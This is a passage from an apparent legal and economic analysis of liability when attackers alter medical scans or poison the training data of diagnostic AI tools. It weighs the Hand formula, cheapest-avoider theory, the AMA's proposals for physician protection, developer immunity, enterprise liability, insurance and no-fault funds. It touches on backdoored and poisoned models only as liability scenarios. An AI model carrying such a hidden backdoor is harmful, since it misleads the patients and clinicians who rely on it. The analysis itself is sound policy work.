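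Even that is optimistic, because the detector read the altered image correctly, so its manufacturer probably isn't liable either. If fault is then divided 50 to 15 between the attacker and the hospital, the hospital's share is 23%. The patient collects about $462,000 under several liability, compared with the full $2,000,000 if section 14 applies to the hospital. The choice of rule therefore matters most when an attack is good enough that the hospital is the only liable party besides the attacker. If the hospital's security was reasonable, the patient collects nothing under either rule, since section 14 applies only to a party that is already liable.

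### What the Hand formula demands

Economists judge liability rules partly by the precautions they encourage. Their usual starting point is a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand about a barge that broke loose and sank in New York Harbor. Hand wrote that a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. For a precaution that lowers the risk without removing it, *P* is the reduction in probability.

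Suppose a hospital could sign its scans digitally and tighten access to the archive for $40,000 a year, and that this would lower the yearly chance of a harmful alteration from 3.5% to 0.5%. If such an alteration would cause a loss of $2,000,000, the expected saving is 3% of that, or $60,000 a year. That is more than the precaution costs, so the hospital is careless if it doesn't take it.

The hospital's own finances may favor the opposite choice. Under several liability it would expect to save 3% of $462,000, about $14,000, and a hospital that considered only its legal bills would leave the archive as it was. The best economic argument for section 14 is that the hospital would expect to save the full $60,000 under it.

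These figures are also invented, and the probability is almost certainly too high, given that nobody has publicly confirmed a case. At $40,000 a year, the precaution has to cut the annual risk by more than two percentage points to pay for itself. If it cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, the expected saving would be $2,000 and the hospital would not be negligent under the formula. A patient's lawyer should reply that the same access controls keep out ransomware gangs and data thieves, so *PL* has to include those losses as well. That argument is sound for passwords and network controls but weaker for digital signatures, which do little against ransomware.

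The formula still works fairly well for an attack that nobody can see, as long as a court applies it to one precaution at a time. If the nodule has been removed from the image, ten more minutes of the radiologist's attention would not reduce the risk, so it is not careless to omit them. The court would assess restricting access to the archive separately, by its own cost and its own effect on the risk. A hospital therefore can't defend weak passwords by proving that its radiologists could never have spotted the manipulation.

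Logging is harder to value because it seldom prevents the first injury. But if good records let a hospital discover a corrupted tool after two months instead of fourteen, they protect a year's worth of later patients, and a court should count the harm to those patients in *L*. Because insurance doesn't prevent injuries, a hospital that fails to buy it is not negligent under the formula, though this may be hard on the patient. The case for insurance therefore needs a different basis.

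### Charging whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, a law professor who later became a federal judge, argued more broadly in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way is to charge the loss to the party that can avoid it most cheaply, whether or not it was careless, and let it decide which precautions are worth buying. Calabresi treated spreading a loss among many people as a separate goal. A $2,000,000 loss can ruin one patient, but spread over a million scans it adds only $2 to the price of each.

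The attacker could avoid the harm for nothing, but charging someone who can't be found changes nobody's behaviour. Among the parties who can be found, the cheapest avoider depends on the attack:

- For an altered scan, it is probably the hospital or the maker of the archive.
- For poisoned training data, it is the manufacturer or the company that supplied the data.
- For a known flaw with no patch, it is usually the manufacturer.
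- For a patch that the hospital could easily have installed, it is the hospital.

When the scan is intact, Calabresi's approach supports a duty for the radiologist to read it, but not making the radiologist bear most of the loss from poisoned data. Reading a scan takes only a few minutes, but in a hospital with 40 chest CTs a day, two extra minutes per scan come to about 490 hours a year. A hundred hospitals with the same tool would use 49,000 hours a year guarding against a fault that the manufacturer could have prevented once. Not all of those hours should be attributed to the risk of sabotage, since careful reading also catches nodules missed by a tool that has not been manipulated.

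The theory works well for attacks that no test can find. A manufacturer that can't detect a backdoor in a purchased model can still choose a more trustworthy supplier, train its own model or keep records that allow a quick recall. Making the manufacturer pay without proof of fault gives it a reason to compare these options, and courts don't have to decide which one it should have chosen.

The theory is less helpful when prevention depends on two parties. A patch protects nobody until the manufacturer has written it and the hospital has installed it, and charging the whole loss to either one weakens the other's incentive to do its part. Contracts can correct this only if the two sides bargain as equals. Courts may also misjudge who could have prevented the loss most cheaply, particularly if the attack is still poorly understood at trial.

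### Protecting physicians

*Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) published its three-way liability framework on 29 October 2026. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against an AI tool harming patients when much of the tool's development and deployment is outside their control.

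Two weeks later the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians who used an AI product as intended (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to answer for harmful errors by tools they require. An older set of AMA principles, printed in Nashville Medical News, put this more strongly, assigning "all applicable liability" to whoever mandates the use of AI. In a statement on the White House's AI action plan, the AMA also argued for limiting physicians' liability on the grounds that fear of it makes them hesitant to adopt AI.

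One objection is that a radiologist shielded from liability has less reason to look carefully at an intact scan. The AMA's condition partly addresses this, because a radiologist who skims every scan that a second-reader tool passes would not meet the condition and would remain liable. However, manufacturers write the instructions, so they could narrow the protection by adding duties that no busy radiologist can meet.

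A law that protects the radiologist from liability also needs to say who pays the radiologist's share. Without such a rule, the patient in the worked case could lose $200,000. Moving the share to a hospital that required the tool would prevent that loss, and it seems fair when the hospital also set the reading speed. If the hospital employs the radiologist, it usually pays already, so the change would mainly spare the radiologist a finding of malpractice.

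Hospitals and device makers would also prefer that others bear the cost. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring these systems, because hospitals can't easily find flaws in a "black box". AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes extra monitoring after sale when the burden doesn't reflect a product's actual risk.

### Immunity for developers

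The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would move liability in the opposite direction by giving AI developers immunity from civil claims when a professional, such as a physician, uses their product to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish technical documentation, tell professionals about the product's known limits and failures, and keep that information up to date. The immunity would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct.

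Supporters can argue that professionals are trained to judge advice, and that the documents would help them do it. Hospitals and patients would benefit from knowing more about how a tool was built. The bargain works fairly well in variant C, where a manufacturer that knew of a serious flaw and kept quiet should lose its immunity. In variant D, the bargain would fail because of the secret payments.

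It fails in variant B, because a manufacturer can't disclose poisoning that it hasn't discovered. The radiologist's documents would accurately describe the tool the manufacturer thought it had made, but not the poisoned one. If the manufacturer were immune, the patient in the worked case could collect $500,000 under several liability, or $1,500,000 if section 14 bound the hospital. The manufacturer is also best placed to vet the training data, and immunity would give it much less reason to do so.

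If Congress adopted this immunity together with the AMA's shield, and didn't reassign the missing shares, only the hospital would be left to pay. Under several liability, the patient would collect $300,000 of a $2,000,000 loss.

### One hospital, one defendant

Enterprise liability would deliberately put the hospital in that position, but would make it answer for everyone working within it. Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler argued for this in 1994, long before diagnostic AI was common. The patient would sue the hospital and would not have to prove whether a radiologist, a technician or a network engineer made the mistake. The hospital controls the archive, the patches, the choice of tool and the time allowed for each scan, so it can weigh these precautions against each other.

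In the worked case, the hospital would take over the radiologist's share and owe $500,000 under several liability, or up to $1,500,000 under section 14. Hospitals could fairly object that they can't inspect the training data, but they can refuse to buy without an indemnity if they have the bargaining power. Enterprise liability would therefore work better if the patient could still sue the manufacturer. In its basic form, it also requires proof that someone in the hospital was at fault, so it would not help a patient harmed by a skilled attack on a well-run archive.

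### Compulsory insurance

The AMA wants the law to make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance. This would protect patients against a start-up that loses in court and can't pay. It wouldn't create liability where none exists, and a policy with a broad cyber exclusion would technically meet the requirement without covering the attack. A useful law would have to require coverage for bodily injury caused by security failures.

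Insurers would find this risk hard to price because they have almost no past claims to study, and one poisoned model could injure patients in hundreds of hospitals at once, whereas ordinary malpractice claims arrive separately. Congress faced a similar problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and agreed to share insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. Public backing for AI insurance would keep cover available, but taxpayers would carry part of the cost of poor security unless the government charged for the backing.

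Motor insurance offers a closer model for cases where the attacker is not found. EU law requires each member state to have a body that compensates people injured by unidentified vehicles, and motor insurers usually finance it. A similar pool, funded by the makers of diagnostic AI and the hospitals that use it, could cover the attacker's 50%. Each defendant would then pay only its own share, and the patient would still receive $2,000,000. Proof would be harder than in motor cases, because a patient may not know that the AI was manipulated, whereas a person hit by a car usually knows that a car was involved.

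### No-fault funds

A fund could go further and compensate patients without proof that anyone was at fault, as Denmark's scheme does for many medical injuries. The United States has done this for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, using a tax on each dose. If hospitals paid $1 for each of 10 million AI-read scans a year, the fund would collect $10 million annually, enough to cover five losses like the nodule patient's before administrative costs.

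Critics object that manufacturers have no reason to improve their security if they pay the same levy whatever they do. The fund could charge more for tools with poor patching records and sue careless manufacturers, although such suits would bring back some of the legal costs the fund was meant to save.

Deciding who is eligible is harder. If the fund pays only for proven cyberattacks, it will turn away many victims of covert ones. If it pays for every cancer that a radiologist and a detector both missed, it becomes a general scheme for diagnostic error and needs a far larger levy. A middle course is to presume causation, as the vaccine programme does for listed injuries that appear within a set time after a dose. A fund for diagnostic AI could presume that manipulation caused any missed nodule on a scan from a period when investigators have established that an intruder controlled the tool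 or the archive. That would help the patient in variant A, who has no picture of the nodule, but only if someone discovered the break-in.
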